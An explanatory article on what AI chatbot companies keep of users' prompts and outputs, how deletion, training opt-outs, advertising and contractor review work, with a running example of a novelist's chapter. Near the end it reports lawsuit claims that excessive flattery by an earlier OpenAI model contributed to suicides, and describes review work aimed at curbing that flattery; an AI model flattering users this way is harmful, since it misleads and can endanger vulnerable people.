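# What AI platforms keep of users' prompts and generated content, and what deletion removes

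## What happens to a prompt after it is sent

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on company servers, not on the user's phone or laptop, and so do most AI writing tools, role-play apps and image generators. The company can keep a copy of any text, picture or recording a user sends, and of what it sends back. Companies usually keep these copies, partly so that people can find their old chats and partly to catch misuse or improve the product. Privacy statements set out how long the copies last. Most services have a delete button, but what it removes depends on the product, the type of account, the user's settings and occasionally a court order.

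A prompt is the text, files, images or voice that a user sends. A program called a model turns it into output, such as an answer, a story or a picture. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes the model as a large set of numbers, called weights, and code that uses them to predict a reply one word at a time. OpenAI makes ChatGPT, Anthropic makes Claude and Google makes Gemini.

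### Where copies arise

Suppose a novelist opens ChatGPT on a free personal account, attaches chapter nine of an unfinished book and asks for a colder ending. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026), a legal study of five consumer chatbots, lists other data that a chat generates, including device and browser identifiers, the IP address, a rough location, timestamps and any safety flags the company's software attaches.

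Encryption protects the chapter in transit, but the company's servers have to decrypt it before the model can process it, so the company then has it in readable form. The model itself keeps no record of the conversation. Each time the novelist writes again, the software sends the model the earlier messages too, which therefore must be stored. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* gives this as one reason for keeping chats for three days even when the user has turned saving off.

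The copy she can see is in her chat history, which keeps her prompts and the outputs until she deletes them. Because she attached the chapter as a file, ChatGPT may also have saved it in a separate file store. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a file saved there remains after she deletes the chat unless she ticks a box to delete both or removes the file by hand. If she had fetched the chapter from a connected Google Drive, disconnecting Drive later would stop future access but would not delete the conversation or the material it used, according to OpenAI's *How to delete and archive chats in ChatGPT*.

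Memory, the facts an assistant stores from one chat for use in later ones, is easier to miss. For example, an assistant might store the fact that a user is writing a novel about her brother's trial. OpenAI warns that deleting the chat does not necessarily delete the memory, so she has to delete them separately.

Other copies never appear in her account at all. An abuse-monitoring log is a copy that a company keeps for a time to detect misuse. On its developer service, OpenAI logs prompts and responses together with the labels that automatic classifiers put on them. ChatGPT's temporary chats, which stay out of the history, can leave a safety copy as well. Where Anthropic's systems flag a chat as a breach of its rules, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the safety score for longer still, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*

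People may read a user's chats. Google has staff and contractors read some Gemini chats to judge the answers, and it disconnects each chat from the user's account before a contractor sees it. Google keeps the reviewed copy even if the user deletes the original. Sending feedback can start the same process, and it gives Google the user's last 24 hours of Gemini chats even when saving is turned off. OpenAI tells consumers that authorised staff and contractors may open their content to investigate abuse, provide support, handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve its models.

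For that last purpose, a company may add chats to its training set, the material it uses to build or refine a model. If the novelist has left the relevant setting on, chapter nine may be included. Companies usually de-identify such chats first by removing names, account links and similar details, so a stranger who opens the copy should not learn whose it is. But OpenAI's promise to delete chats does not cover those it has already de-identified and disconnected from the account, so the text of her chapter could remain after she deletes the chat.

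Finally, companies make backups in case their systems fail. Data that a user deletes can remain in Google's encrypted backups for months after it leaves the main storage.

A single request may not produce all of these. Without an attachment there is no separate file, and with memory off there should be no memory. Still, the novelist can see only the copies in her account, and she has to rely on what the company says about the rest.

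### Hiding, deleting and unlearning

ChatGPT's chat list is a poor guide to what OpenAI stores. Archiving a chat only removes it from the main list, and the chat stays on OpenAI's servers for as long as it would have otherwise. A temporary chat never appears in the list, but OpenAI may still have a copy.

Google, which describes deletion in the most detail, aims to remove the data from view immediately, then clears it from its storage systems, and the backups expire later. The delay often includes a recovery period in case somebody deleted the data by accident. OpenAI and Anthropic remove a deleted chat from the user's history immediately and from their back-end systems some weeks later. All three companies make exceptions, mainly for security and legal duties.

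Removing the chapter from an already trained model is different from deleting a stored file, because training does not store texts as files. During training, the model guesses the next word of a sentence ("Instead of turning left, she turned ..." is OpenAI's example), and the software adjusts the model's weights slightly to improve later guesses. This is repeated across millions of sentences. OpenAI concludes that its models keep no copies of their training data.

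That is a fair description of the mechanism, since nobody could open the weights and find chapter nine there as a document, but it would go too far as a promise that a text cannot come out again. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports the extraction of long, near-verbatim parts of copyrighted books from four commercial models, so the weights can evidently hold enough of a text to reproduce it. Well-known books probably occur many times in training data, and OpenAI removes duplicates to lower the risk of repetition, so a chapter that went in once is much less likely to come out whole.

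Researchers call removing such influence machine unlearning. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue for reserving the term for removal that meets one strict test. Call the training set *D* and the material to remove *F*, here the chapter. Unlearning has worked if the altered model is indistinguishable from one the company would have got by retraining from scratch on *D* without *F*. Because training involves chance, two runs on the same data give different weights, so the test compares the probability distributions of the models each procedure could produce. For exact unlearning, the two distributions must be identical, while for approximate unlearning, the distance between them must stay within a stated tolerance.

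Retraining without the chapter passes this test by definition, but, as *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) points out, it is far too expensive to do on request for models with billions or trillions of weights. SISA training, an older method, splits the data into parts before training so that a deletion requires retraining only the part concerned. A company cannot apply it to a model that has already been trained without it.

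Yoon and colleagues argue that most of what researchers now publish as unlearning only trains a model to refuse, lowers the probability of certain sentences or filters the output. They accept that this is useful for safety and product rules, but object that it leaves the influence of the data in place. Rewording the question, asking it in another language or training the model a little further is often enough to bring back the supposedly forgotten material. So if a chatbot declines to recite chapter nine, the novelist has learned very little about whether training on it left a trace.

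*Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research up to August 2026, stresses that successfully removing text from a model does not remove it from the rest of the product. The text may remain in memories, caches or search indexes, and the system can retrieve it from there.

Anthropic says that chats a user deletes will not go into future training, but that they stay in training runs already under way and in finished models.

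She should probably worry more about the stored chat than about the model's weights, because the chat is complete, readable and tied to her name. In *Position*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) argue more broadly that the debate about AI and privacy has focused too narrowly on models repeating their training data. They classify the exposure of a full transcript, for instance through a breach or a legal proceeding, as a separate kind of incident in which the model plays no direct part.

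### Three ways in

The novelist's chapter could have reached the same model by another route, and different rules would then apply to it.

A consumer account is a personal account, free or paid, under the company's consumer terms and privacy policy. Claude Pro and Max and ChatGPT Plus and Pro are all consumer plans. OpenAI may train on what users write on these accounts unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Christakis compared ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek in February 2026 and found that all five trained on consumer chats by default.

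A business account belongs to an organisation, such as the novelist's publisher or the university where she teaches. OpenAI and Anthropic do not train on the content of these accounts unless the organisation agrees. But the organisation is the customer, and its administrators can access her chats. OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* warns of this, and Anthropic likewise lets a business customer view and export its users' conversations. If she wants to keep her chats from her publisher, a personal account with training switched off might be more private.

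The API is a connection through which one company's software sends prompts to a model that another company runs. A novelist using a writing app would never see the API, but the app would send her chapter through it. OpenAI has not trained on API data since March 2023 unless the customer opts in. By default it keeps abuse-monitoring logs, and some API features also store what OpenAI calls application state, the data a feature needs to work, in some cases until the customer deletes it.

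Each route has its own documents, and users can easily read the wrong one. OpenAI's European policy does not apply to content that the company handles for API and other business customers, so a user of the writing app could not rely on ChatGPT's privacy policy to learn how her chapter is handled. Anthropic makes the same distinction. Its *Updates to our Privacy Policy* lists July 2026 changes that cover the Free, Pro and Max plans but not business and developer services.

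### Who handles the text, and who decides

Several companies may be behind a writing app. The app is the product the novelist sees. The model maker is the company that trained the model. The host is the company whose servers run the model for her request. It may not be the model maker, since cloud companies such as Amazon also run other firms' models. Some apps use a router, a service such as OpenRouter that forwards each prompt to one of many hosts. With ChatGPT, OpenAI is both the app's company and the model maker, but it still stores some content on the systems of outside service providers. When four separate firms fill the four roles, each may hold a copy of the prompt for a time.

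European data protection law distinguishes between the controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and the processor, which handles the data on the controller's instructions. OpenAI's *Data processing addendum* (2024), a contract for business customers, names the customer as controller and OpenAI as processor. The roles depend on the data, so one company can be both. Anthropic, for example, is the controller for chats on a personal Claude account and the processor for those on an employer's. When an app runs on Claude behind the scenes, the controller is the app's company, according to an earlier version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*.

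If the novelist used the writing app, she would therefore send a request to see or delete her chapter to the app's company, even though a much larger firm produced the new ending. But a processor may also keep a copy for its own purposes, as OpenAI does in its abuse-monitoring logs. Anthropic normally deletes API prompts and outputs after a set time but may keep them longer to enforce its usage policy, according to its *How long do you store my organization's data?*

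Anyone who types text into an AI service can ask who holds a copy, how long they keep it, what they use it for, and what deletion does to it. The answers can differ between copies, even if the person sent the text only once.

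## How to read a privacy statement

A privacy statement sets out what a company allows itself to do with people's data and makes some promises about what it will not do. Few people read one through. The leading chatbots' policies take over 20 minutes to read (Cawley, 2026, *Privacy policies on top LLMs take over 20 minutes to read*), and much of the text covers cookies, payment records and marketing emails. It is quicker to look for the clauses that answer the four questions of who holds the data, how long they keep it, what they use it for and what deletion removes.

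The wording of a privacy statement matters because regulators can hold a company to it. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) explains that in the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, can require businesses to disclose how they handle data and to follow those disclosures. By then, the FTC had made three companies delete the personal data they had used to train AI systems and the algorithms themselves, but it had not yet acted against a large chatbot developer over privacy.

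Asking a chatbot to summarize the policy saves time but is a little risky. King and colleagues coded their documents by hand because they did not trust a language model to read them without inventing things. Models have improved since, but any number of days given in a summary is still worth checking against the policy.

### Which documents to open

The novelist first needs to know which product she is using, and on which plan. EFF's *Privacy Considerations with AI Tools*, a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, applies the label "AI" to anything that companies market as such. That takes in chatbots, grammar tools, plug-ins and features inside an operating system, and each may come with its own statement. The plan matters because, as OpenAI tells its consumer users, the plan, the account type and any workspace settings determine which privacy controls they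 get. Once she knows the product, the company that runs it and the plan, she can open four kinds of document:

- The privacy policy gives the legal frame: what the company collects, why, and to whom it may pass the data.
- The terms of use, and the usage policies that go with them, set the rules a user must not break. They matter here because a breach often allows the company to keep the text for longer.
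- Help-centre pages deal with single features, such as file storage or temporary chats, and often give the actual number of days.
- In-product notices are the sign-up screens, the settings and the small print near the chat box.

King and colleagues used a similar method to study Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which by some estimates together have nearly 90% of the US chatbot market. For each company, they started with the main privacy policy as it stood in May 2025 and followed its links to anything that covered the chatbot. Some of this material was too general, so they also opened a new account with each service and collected the documents linked from the sign-up screens, chat window and settings. They collected 28 documents in total, including six from OpenAI: the main policy, a data processing addendum and four FAQ pages.

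In nearly every case they found practices in the extra documents that were missing from the company's main policy. Amazon's privacy policy, for example, did not mention AI training, but a notice inside Amazon's chatbot, Nova, said the company may review and keep users' interactions to develop its services, including AI models. Similarly, according to OpenAI's European privacy policy, the novelist can delete a conversation and it will normally be gone from the company's systems within 30 days. She would have to open a help page to learn that the file with chapter nine in it can outlast the conversation.

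The ordinary reason for this is that a main policy has to cover everything a company offers, so it uses broad categories, while a help page covers one feature and staff can rewrite it when the feature changes. King and colleagues concede that some of the help pages were clearer and simpler than the policies, and that a link inside the chat window may reach people when they need it. But they object that California's privacy law expects the policy itself to be comprehensive, and they want companies to put every practice in the main policy and repeat it elsewhere. They also write that longer disclosures are no solution. It is hard to see how a company could satisfy both demands without a much better format, which is roughly what they go on to recommend.

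### OpenAI's European policy, clause by clause

OpenAI's European privacy policy of 24 August 2026 is good to practise on because it contains all the usual clauses. Suppose the novelist lives in Edinburgh and has a free ChatGPT account.

She should start with the scope, because the rest of the policy helps her only if it covers the product she uses. OpenAI wrote this version for people in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland. The policy covers chapter nine if she pastes it into ChatGPT, but not if she uses the writing app, because API and business content are excluded.

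Definitions can narrow a policy. OpenAI defines "Content" as personal data that the user provides in the input, such as prompts, files, images and audio. The definition does not mention replies, so it is unclear whether text that ChatGPT writes counts as Content, although users can delete whole conversations. OpenAI names the controller near the end of the policy. It is an Irish company for people in the European Economic Area and Switzerland, and a San Francisco company for everybody else. Users in the UK are therefore covered by the European policy, but their controller is the American company.

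The purposes come next, and OpenAI lists eight. The words to look for are "improve", "develop" and "research", because they often cover training. OpenAI writes that it may use Content to improve its services, "for example to train the models that power ChatGPT", and "for example" leaves room for other uses. King and colleagues treat "may" as a yes unless the company expressly rules the practice out. That is the prudent reading for a user, but "may" strictly expresses permission and does not prove that anybody trained a model on a particular chapter.

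European law requires a legal basis for each use of personal data, and OpenAI matches purposes to bases in a table at the end of its policy. The table is easy to skip, but it contains some of the policy's most concrete information. One possible basis is a contract, because OpenAI needs the prompt to answer it. Another is the user's consent. A third is "legitimate interests", roughly a business need that does not override people's rights. The basis determines what the novelist can do. She can withdraw consent, and she can object to uses that rest on legitimate interests, which include training at OpenAI. All the companies in King and colleagues' sample that referred to European law claimed legitimate interests as their basis for collecting data.

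The table also shows that OpenAI uses content for training if the setting is on or if the user gives feedback, so a single rating may be enough even with the setting off.

If a user with a free account consents, OpenAI uses their past chats to make ads more relevant. If they refuse, they may still see generic ads, which OpenAI chooses partly from the context of the current chat, without relying on consent. They can avoid both kinds of ads by paying for a Plus or Pro plan, or by choosing a free option with no ads and tighter limits. Someone who had read only the word "generic" would probably not expect the ads to depend on what they were typing.

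The event that starts a retention period is more informative than the number of days. OpenAI first promises to keep personal data only as long as it needs to for its services or "other legitimate business purposes", which rules out very little. Anthropic uses a similar phrase, "as long as reasonably necessary", and so did Meta in the policy that King and colleagues read. A phrase like this is a reason to read on or find the help page. Further down, OpenAI distinguishes between data it keeps until the user deletes them, data it deletes automatically, and data it keeps for longer. The 30 days begin when the novelist deletes a chat, so the count never starts for a chat she doesn't delete.

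Exceptions tend to follow the word "unless". OpenAI's cover legal duties, fraud and abuse, security, and financial records. When OpenAI bans an account or a piece of content for breaking its rules, it may keep the data, and the policy sets no time limit. This could matter to somebody who writes violent fiction. The legal exception includes subpoenas and court orders that arrive after a user deletes their data. OpenAI relied on its duty to follow the law when it complied with an order in its dispute with *The New York Times* while contesting that order. OpenAI's deletion promise does not cover de-identified text, which the company may keep using and share with third parties, though it promises not to re-identify anyone unless the law requires it.

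In the sharing clause, the reader should look for the kinds of recipient and who decides when data is shared. OpenAI lists its vendors by category, such as hosting, customer service and web analytics, without naming them, and says that they act on its instructions. The wording on authorities is looser. OpenAI may share personal data with government bodies, "industry peers" or other third parties, including when it decides, "in our sole discretion", that somebody broke its terms. If the company goes bankrupt or changes hands, user data may pass to the successor with the other assets. If someone signs up with a work address, OpenAI may tell the employer that the account exists.

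Many policies also promise not to sell personal data. All five providers that Christakis examined make some version of this promise, and he regards it as genuine. It means that the provider does not give user data to others for their own commercial use. Cloud companies, analytics firms and review contractors can still handle chats on the provider's behalf. Many of these firms do useful work, such as safety auditing, and contracts limit what they may do with the data, but Christakis objects that users cannot find out who they are.

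Two studies examined chatbots' data traffic, which readers of a privacy statement cannot see. *Prompt like a Butterfly, Sting like a Tracker* (Oliveira, Sanchez and colleagues, 2026) analysed the websites and mobile apps of nine chatbot services for third-party advertising and tracking software. Several providers passed chat titles, prompts or screenshots to outside companies, often with a persistent identifier that could link them to a person. A title alone can reveal a lot, since it usually summarises the chat. Some services also gave conversations a public web address without any access control, so trackers that received the address could read the whole exchange. *Tracking Conversations* (2026) found that several chatbots exposed users' names or email addresses through customer-support widgets, analytics tools and advertising tags. Private modes reduced this tracking substantially. A category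 such as "web analytics services" in a privacy statement may therefore cover more than a user would guess, though neither study shows that every chatbot shares data in these ways.

The clause on changes is usually short, but it applies to all the others. OpenAI promises to publish any new version of its policy, with the date, on the same page unless the law requires some other notice, but it does not promise an email. King and colleagues found that most companies do email customers about substantial changes to the main policy, but not about new or altered help pages, which contain much of the detail. Several policies changed during their study. Most importantly, Anthropic trained on a user's chats only with explicit permission until September 2025, when it made training the default. OpenAI's help pages carry labels such as "Updated: 7 days ago", which do not show what changed, so it is sensible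 to save a dated copy of any page one relies on.

### What two studies of the policies found

King and colleagues based their analysis of 28 documents mainly on the California Consumer Privacy Act, the most comprehensive privacy law in the United States, which all six companies must follow for Californian customers. The Act allows companies to collect personal data, but they must disclose which categories they collected over the past year, from which sources, for what business purpose and to whom they pass them. It also gives people rights such as correction and deletion. King's team turned these principles, and a few from European law, into labels for passages of text, and added labels for AI practices that the law does not mention. One team member labeled each document and another checked the result.

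Their main finding is that all six companies appear to train on consumer chats by default. The finding is hedged with good reason, since for Amazon they relied on the notice inside Nova and marked the practice "not specified" in their own summary table. They also write in the text that Google offers no clear way to opt out, but list one in the table. A user who spends ten minutes on these policies is unlikely to do better than five researchers with a coding scheme.

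They also list Amazon, Meta and OpenAI among the companies that keep chats indefinitely. But "indefinitely" covers different situations. OpenAI keeps a chat until the user deletes it, while Meta said only that it would keep chats as long as it needed them. Elsewhere in the paper, they write that all six companies seem to keep at least some chats with no time limit, mostly for safety investigations or quality checks.

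Only Microsoft described removing names, phone numbers and similar details from chats before training on them. No company made clear when, or whether, it separates a stored chat from the user's identity, so the novelist could read all 28 documents without learning how long chapter nine stays attached to her name. The researchers acknowledge that their study covers only six large American companies, leaves out some of those companies' lesser documents and, apart from Anthropic's switch, describes policies as of May 2025.

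Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, collected his material on the five chatbots between 1 and 23 February 2026. He read the companies' policies, terms, help pages and product announcements, and captured the chatbots' warnings, switches and settings screens. Where the documents were incomplete or inconsistent, he recorded the ambiguity as a finding instead of guessing. He left out business accounts, the API, voice modes, users under 18, and assistants that are mainly built into other products, such as Microsoft's Copilot and Meta AI. Only ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude therefore appear in both studies.

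Christakis concludes that the five services he studied show "structural opacity" rather than "a landscape of abuse". The companies publish most of the rules, but in dense language and across several documents, which a user about to type something private is unlikely to read. All five reserve the right to have people read chats, for instance, but only Gemini prominently warns users about this in its interface. *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, his shorter account of the study, describes most of the protections as promise-based, since they depend on wording and settings that the companies can revise.

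The evidence that companies are unclear about their rules is stronger than the evidence that they follow them. Christakis compared what the companies publish, which shows whether users can find out the rules, but did not audit their systems. The comparison could therefore hardly have revealed a company that was secretly breaking its rules.

Less well-known assistants give users even less information. The technology site Cybernews reviewed the privacy policies of 17 AI assistants, and Louda summarises the results for a Czech trade magazine in *Co se děje s vašimi daty v AI chatbotech?* Ten of the companies said only that they keep data for as long as necessary. Five gave a clear answer about deleted chats. OpenAI, Anthropic, Merlin AI and SpaceXAI, the company behind Grok, promise to remove them within 30 days, and Venice AI says it does not store chats at all. None of the 17 explicitly ruled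 out training on what users type, and Poe, Monica, MiniMax, Arena and Overchat AI did not address the question. Louda notes that a company may delete chats without mentioning it in its policy, but users have no way of knowing whether it does.

### How long a chat stays if nobody deletes it

Many advertised retention periods apply only after the user has deleted something. The table gives the default for a chat on a personal account that the user does not delete. The ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini entries draw mainly on the companies' own pages. The Perplexity entry comes second-hand from *Rankings · AI Assistants*, a comparison list by Digital Rights at Pitt. The last three rows come from King and colleagues and are older, so users of those services should check them again.

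| Chatbot | What happens to a chat the user never deletes | Source and date |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Stays in the account until the user deletes it, even if archived | OpenAI, December 2026 |
| Claude, training on (the default) | Anthropic may hold it for up to five years | Christakis, February 2026 |
| Claude, training off | Stays in the history until the user deletes it | Anthropic, undated |
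| Gemini | Google deletes it after 18 months | Google, undated |
| Perplexity | Stays until the user deletes it | Digital Rights at Pitt, undated |
| Meta AI | No stated limit | King and colleagues, May 2025 |
| Amazon Nova | No stated limit | King and colleagues, May 2025 |
| Microsoft Copilot | Microsoft deletes chats periodically | King and colleagues, May 2025 |

Of the three largest services in the table, only Gemini automatically deletes old chats under a published default. Users can change the period in their activity settings, according to the July 2026 version of Google's privacy hub. King and colleagues list three months and 36 months as the alternatives. Under a separate rule, Google keeps chats for up to three years if human reviewers have read them.

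Claude's retention periods need the most careful reading. Both studies give 30 days for people who turn training off and five years for people who leave it on. On its help page, however, Anthropic counts the 30 days from when the user deletes a conversation, so a user who has turned training off and never deletes anything could still find a two-year-old chat in her history, and Anthropic would still have it too. According to Christakis, deleting a conversation also cuts the five-year period short.

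## Turning off training use, and who may still read the chat

Whether a company trains on a chat is separate from how long it keeps the chat, although Anthropic and Google link the two. Christakis and King and colleagues found that training is on by default in all the large chatbots they compared, but users can usually turn it off in their settings. OpenAI argues that real conversations make its models more accurate, safer and better at solving users' specific problems, but those benefits hardly justify training on chats without asking first.

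### Where the switch is

The table draws on OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* and on the help pages of Anthropic and Google.

| Chatbot | Where to turn training off | Chats from before the change | Chats from after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Settings, Data controls, "Improve the model for everyone" | OpenAI makes no promise to leave them out | Stay in the history |
| Claude | Privacy settings, model improvement | Anthropic leaves them out of future training | Stay in the history |
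| Gemini | Settings & help, Activity, "Keep activity" | Google makes no promise to leave them out | Do not appear in the history; Google keeps them for 72 hours |

If the novelist sent chapter nine to ChatGPT last spring with the training setting on, turning the setting off now does not withdraw the chapter, because OpenAI promises only to exclude new conversations from training. OpenAI does not define "new conversation", so a fresh chat is safer for chapter ten than adding to the old one.

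ChatGPT's training setting is on by default in the paid Plus and Pro plans too. Voice mode has its own control, which someone who dictates drafts would also need to find. Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, has a separate control for the extra material it takes from a programmer's working environment. A signed-in user's choice applies to both the website and the phone apps, but ChatGPT saves a signed-out user's choice only in the browser where they made it.

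On a teenager's account that is linked to a parent's, the parent may control the setting that turns off training use. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Mining Kids' ChatGPT Data To Train LLMs* reports a proposed class action from October 2026 that accuses OpenAI of training on data from millions of young users without valid consent. No court had tested the claim at that point.

Google users lose more features when they turn off training. With Keep activity off, new chats no longer appear in the history, and Gemini loses its connection to services such as Google Workspace. Users who want to keep their chat history therefore have to let Google train on it. Christakis objects to this kind of trade-off and recommends that companies let people keep their full history with training off, as OpenAI and Anthropic already do. A separate setting, off by default, covers voice recordings, videos and shared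 screens from Gemini Live, Google's spoken mode, but Keep activity controls the transcripts of those conversations. Google also warns that none of these settings stops it from anonymising chats and using the resulting data to improve its services.

For a single sensitive text, using a temporary chat in ChatGPT or Gemini, or an incognito chat in Claude, is quicker than changing the main setting. The companies do not train on these chats even when the main setting allows training. If a user later saves a temporary chat in ChatGPT, it becomes an ordinary chat and the main setting applies to it.

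### Claude's five-year condition

As with Gemini, the training choice in Claude also changes how long the company keeps the text, but Claude users who refuse training keep their chat history. Before Anthropic made training the default in 2025, its help page *I would like to input sensitive data into Free or Claude Pro* listed only two kinds of chat that the company might train on: those that users submitted with feedback or a request, and those that came up for safety review.

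Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) required users to choose whether to allow training on their chats. New users choose at sign-up. Existing users saw a pop-up window, and after 8 October 2025 they could not keep using Claude without choosing. If users allow training, Anthropic can keep their chats for up to five years. If they refuse, the earlier 30-day rule still applies. The longer period applies only to chats that users start or resume with the setting on, so reopening an old conversation to ask one more question probably brings all of it under the five-year rule.

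Anthropic's reasons are that longer retention supports its work on new models, and that the chats help it build systems that catch scams and abuse with fewer false alarms about harmless conversations. Fewer false alarms would matter to people who write crime fiction. Anthropic also says it de-identifies the copies it keeps for five years in its training pipelines.

Christakis wants companies to keep chats for the same length of time whether or not users allow training on them. A company that trains on chats has to hold them while it builds the model, so some difference is reasonable. But five years is a long time when companies replace their models every few months, and Anthropic did not explain the figure in its announcement.

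### Why training is hard to undo

Turning off any of these settings does not change existing models. Short of retraining a model, the methods for making it forget a text are unreliable, so what a company filters out before training matters more than anything it does afterwards.

The usual filter is deduplication, which removes extra copies of repeated passages from the training data. Ntumba (2026), in *AI models may retain and expose sensitive personal data despite industry safeguards*, describes an Imperial College London study that found a serious gap in this method. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye's group showed in *Nature Communications* in January 2026 that models also memorise from passages that are similar but not identical, which the researchers call "mosaic memory".

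In one study, a copy with a tenth of its content changed had 60 to 80 per cent of the effect on memorisation that an exact copy has, and even copies with half their content changed still had some effect. Near-copies are also common in real training datasets, where passages with 1,000 exact duplicates had over 20,000 near-duplicates that standard detection missed.

A writer's successive drafts are almost always near-duplicates. Suppose the novelist sends ten drafts of chapter nine, each about a tenth different from the rest. If the effects simply add up, the ten drafts would affect the model about as much as six to eight identical copies, and a filter that looks for exact repeats would miss much of the text. Ten is still very few compared with the thousands of near-copies in those datasets, so the chance of a stranger extracting the chapter from a model is probably low. The risk should be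 higher for text that many people send in slightly different versions. Ntumba gives the example of a team on a confidential project, where one person asks a chatbot to improve an email, another to rewrite some slides and a third to draft talking points.

The researchers suggest filters that look for similarity as well as exact repetition. They concede that stricter filtering could remove valuable training data and make the models worse, which may be why companies have kept using the simpler method.

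### What the switch leaves on

Chatbots invite users to rate answers with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and a rating can override the opt-out. In ChatGPT, rating one answer allows OpenAI to train on the entire conversation. If the novelist attached chapter nine at the start and gives a thumbs-up to a suggested synonym forty messages later, that includes the chapter.

Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar arrangement. Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it after unlinking it from the user's email address. It does not combine the conversation with the user's other chats, and it excludes raw files from connected services such as Google Drive unless the user copied their text into the chat. By contrast, the 24 hours of chats that Google collects with feedback can span more than one conversation and include uploads and content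 from connected apps.

Google says the context helps it understand the feedback, and an engineer would indeed learn very little from a thumbs-down alone. Christakis objects that one click silently overrides a choice the user made for the whole account, though he does not dispute that companies need feedback. He recommends an opt-out that feedback cannot undo. Asking users, when they click, whether to include the conversation would also help a lot.

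Safety checks also continue after a user opts out of training. If Anthropic's classifiers flag a chat, the company may still use it for safety research and to train its abuse-detection models, according to Anthropic's *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*. Google still uses human reviewers for safety purposes when Keep activity is off. OpenAI makes a narrower exception for its Trusted Access programmes, such as Daybreak, which help approved users with more sensitive work. It may train on what people write in those sessions despite the opt-out, to strengthen its safeguards against cyber misuse.

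### Advertising in ChatGPT

Turning off training use does not affect advertising either. OpenAI began testing ads in the United States on 9 February 2026, according to its *Ads in ChatGPT*, and has since been extending the test to other regions. Ads may appear below answers for adults on the Free plan and on Go, a cheaper paid plan. OpenAI is also testing ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image.

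OpenAI's ad settings are under Ads controls, separate from the training switch. One setting turns personalised ads on or off, and another lets OpenAI use past chats and memory to personalise them. With both on, OpenAI can choose an ad partly from what a user discussed weeks ago. With personalisation off, it still uses the current chat to choose ads, whatever the training setting. Users can clear the data that OpenAI holds for ads, which may take up to 30 days to leave its servers.

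Accounts differ on whether ad personalisation is on by default. Christakis found that it was in the American test, and that it drew on past chats and memories if memory was also on. Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* describes a rollout in which OpenAI asks people first and does not use their earlier chats for ads in the meantime. The two accounts probably describe different regions. OpenAI did not offer personalised ads in the European Economic Area or Switzerland at first, and its European policy relies on consent for them.

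OpenAI says ads help pay for the expensive infrastructure behind its free and cheap plans. It says advertisers receive only totals, such as views and clicks, and never see chats or memories. It does not place ads in temporary chats or next to conversations about health, mental health or politics. These limits are useful, but keeping ads away from a conversation about depression requires software that can identify the topic.

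Google does not use Gemini chats to choose ads and promises to tell users clearly if that changes. Anthropic says it does not use the chats it trains on to market anything to people. Christakis thinks these positions may not last as the companies look for revenue. He advises companies to do without chatbot ads if they cannot protect both privacy and trust.

### Who reads the chats

The model maker's staff may read a chat, and so may contractors and outside firms that do data annotation, which means rating, labelling or correcting a model's replies to improve the model. OpenAI says it may send selected portions of users' content to service providers for annotation and safety. It logs every access to user content and trains people with that access in security and privacy. It asks users not to enter sensitive information they would not want reviewed.

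In September 2026, Cox (2026) reported in 404 Media's *Inside ‘Project Lily’* that OpenAI uses hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes whole conversations, and rate the replies. He worked from leaked internal documents and real prompts he had seen. OpenAI calls the work Project Lily internally. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), which draws on the same reporting, adds that reviewers check whether a reply answers the question and look for condescension, emojis, flattery and stock "AI-speak". They also enforce a rule that ChatGPT must not talk as if it had a life of its own, for example by mentioning its tastes "as a chef".

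The reviewers do not see usernames, and OpenAI first runs the text through a program called Privacy Filter to remove personal information. OpenAI acknowledged to 404 Media that sensitive details can still get through. Constantin (2026) reports in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* that OpenAI acknowledges on its Privacy Filter page that the program can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has little context. Above the prompt, reviewers can also see a summary of the user's memories, which sometimes shows what the person has used ChatGPT for and roughly where they live. The novelist's summary might mention Edinburgh and a book about her brother's trial, which would be enough to identify her without her name.

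The best argument for human review is what the reviewers look for. Plaintiffs claim in lawsuits that excessive flattery by an earlier OpenAI model, 4o, contributed to several suicides, and part of Project Lily's purpose is to make ChatGPT flatter people less. Google's reviewers judge whether answers are poor, inaccurate or harmful and write better ones, which Google uses to improve its models. Google also says the law sometimes requires people to review the problems that users report. A company probably could not do all of this with software alone, since the software would share some of the faults it was checking for.

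The companies' case is weaker on consent. When 404 Media asked where OpenAI tells users that people may read their chats, the company did not answer until after the story appeared, when it pointed to a help page. Someone who works with the prompts told Cox that users would not imagine a contractor analysing their conversations. The same month, two ChatGPT users filed a proposed class action. According to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*, they allege that OpenAI misled them about privacy because "strangers" at outside companies review millions of conversations without users' consent.

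Much of this is no longer in dispute. OpenAI's help page mentions human review, and the company has acknowledged that its filtering is imperfect. The number of conversations and the claim of deception are the plaintiffs' allegations. OpenAI can cite the help page in its defence, but the plaintiffs can reply that very few people read it.

European law may be stricter on this point. Constantin cites a September 2025 judgment in which the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that a company must inform people when it collects their data, whether or not the recipient of the data could identify them. On that reading, removing usernames does not excuse OpenAI from telling users about the contractors. It remains unsettled whether a sentence on a help page is enough.

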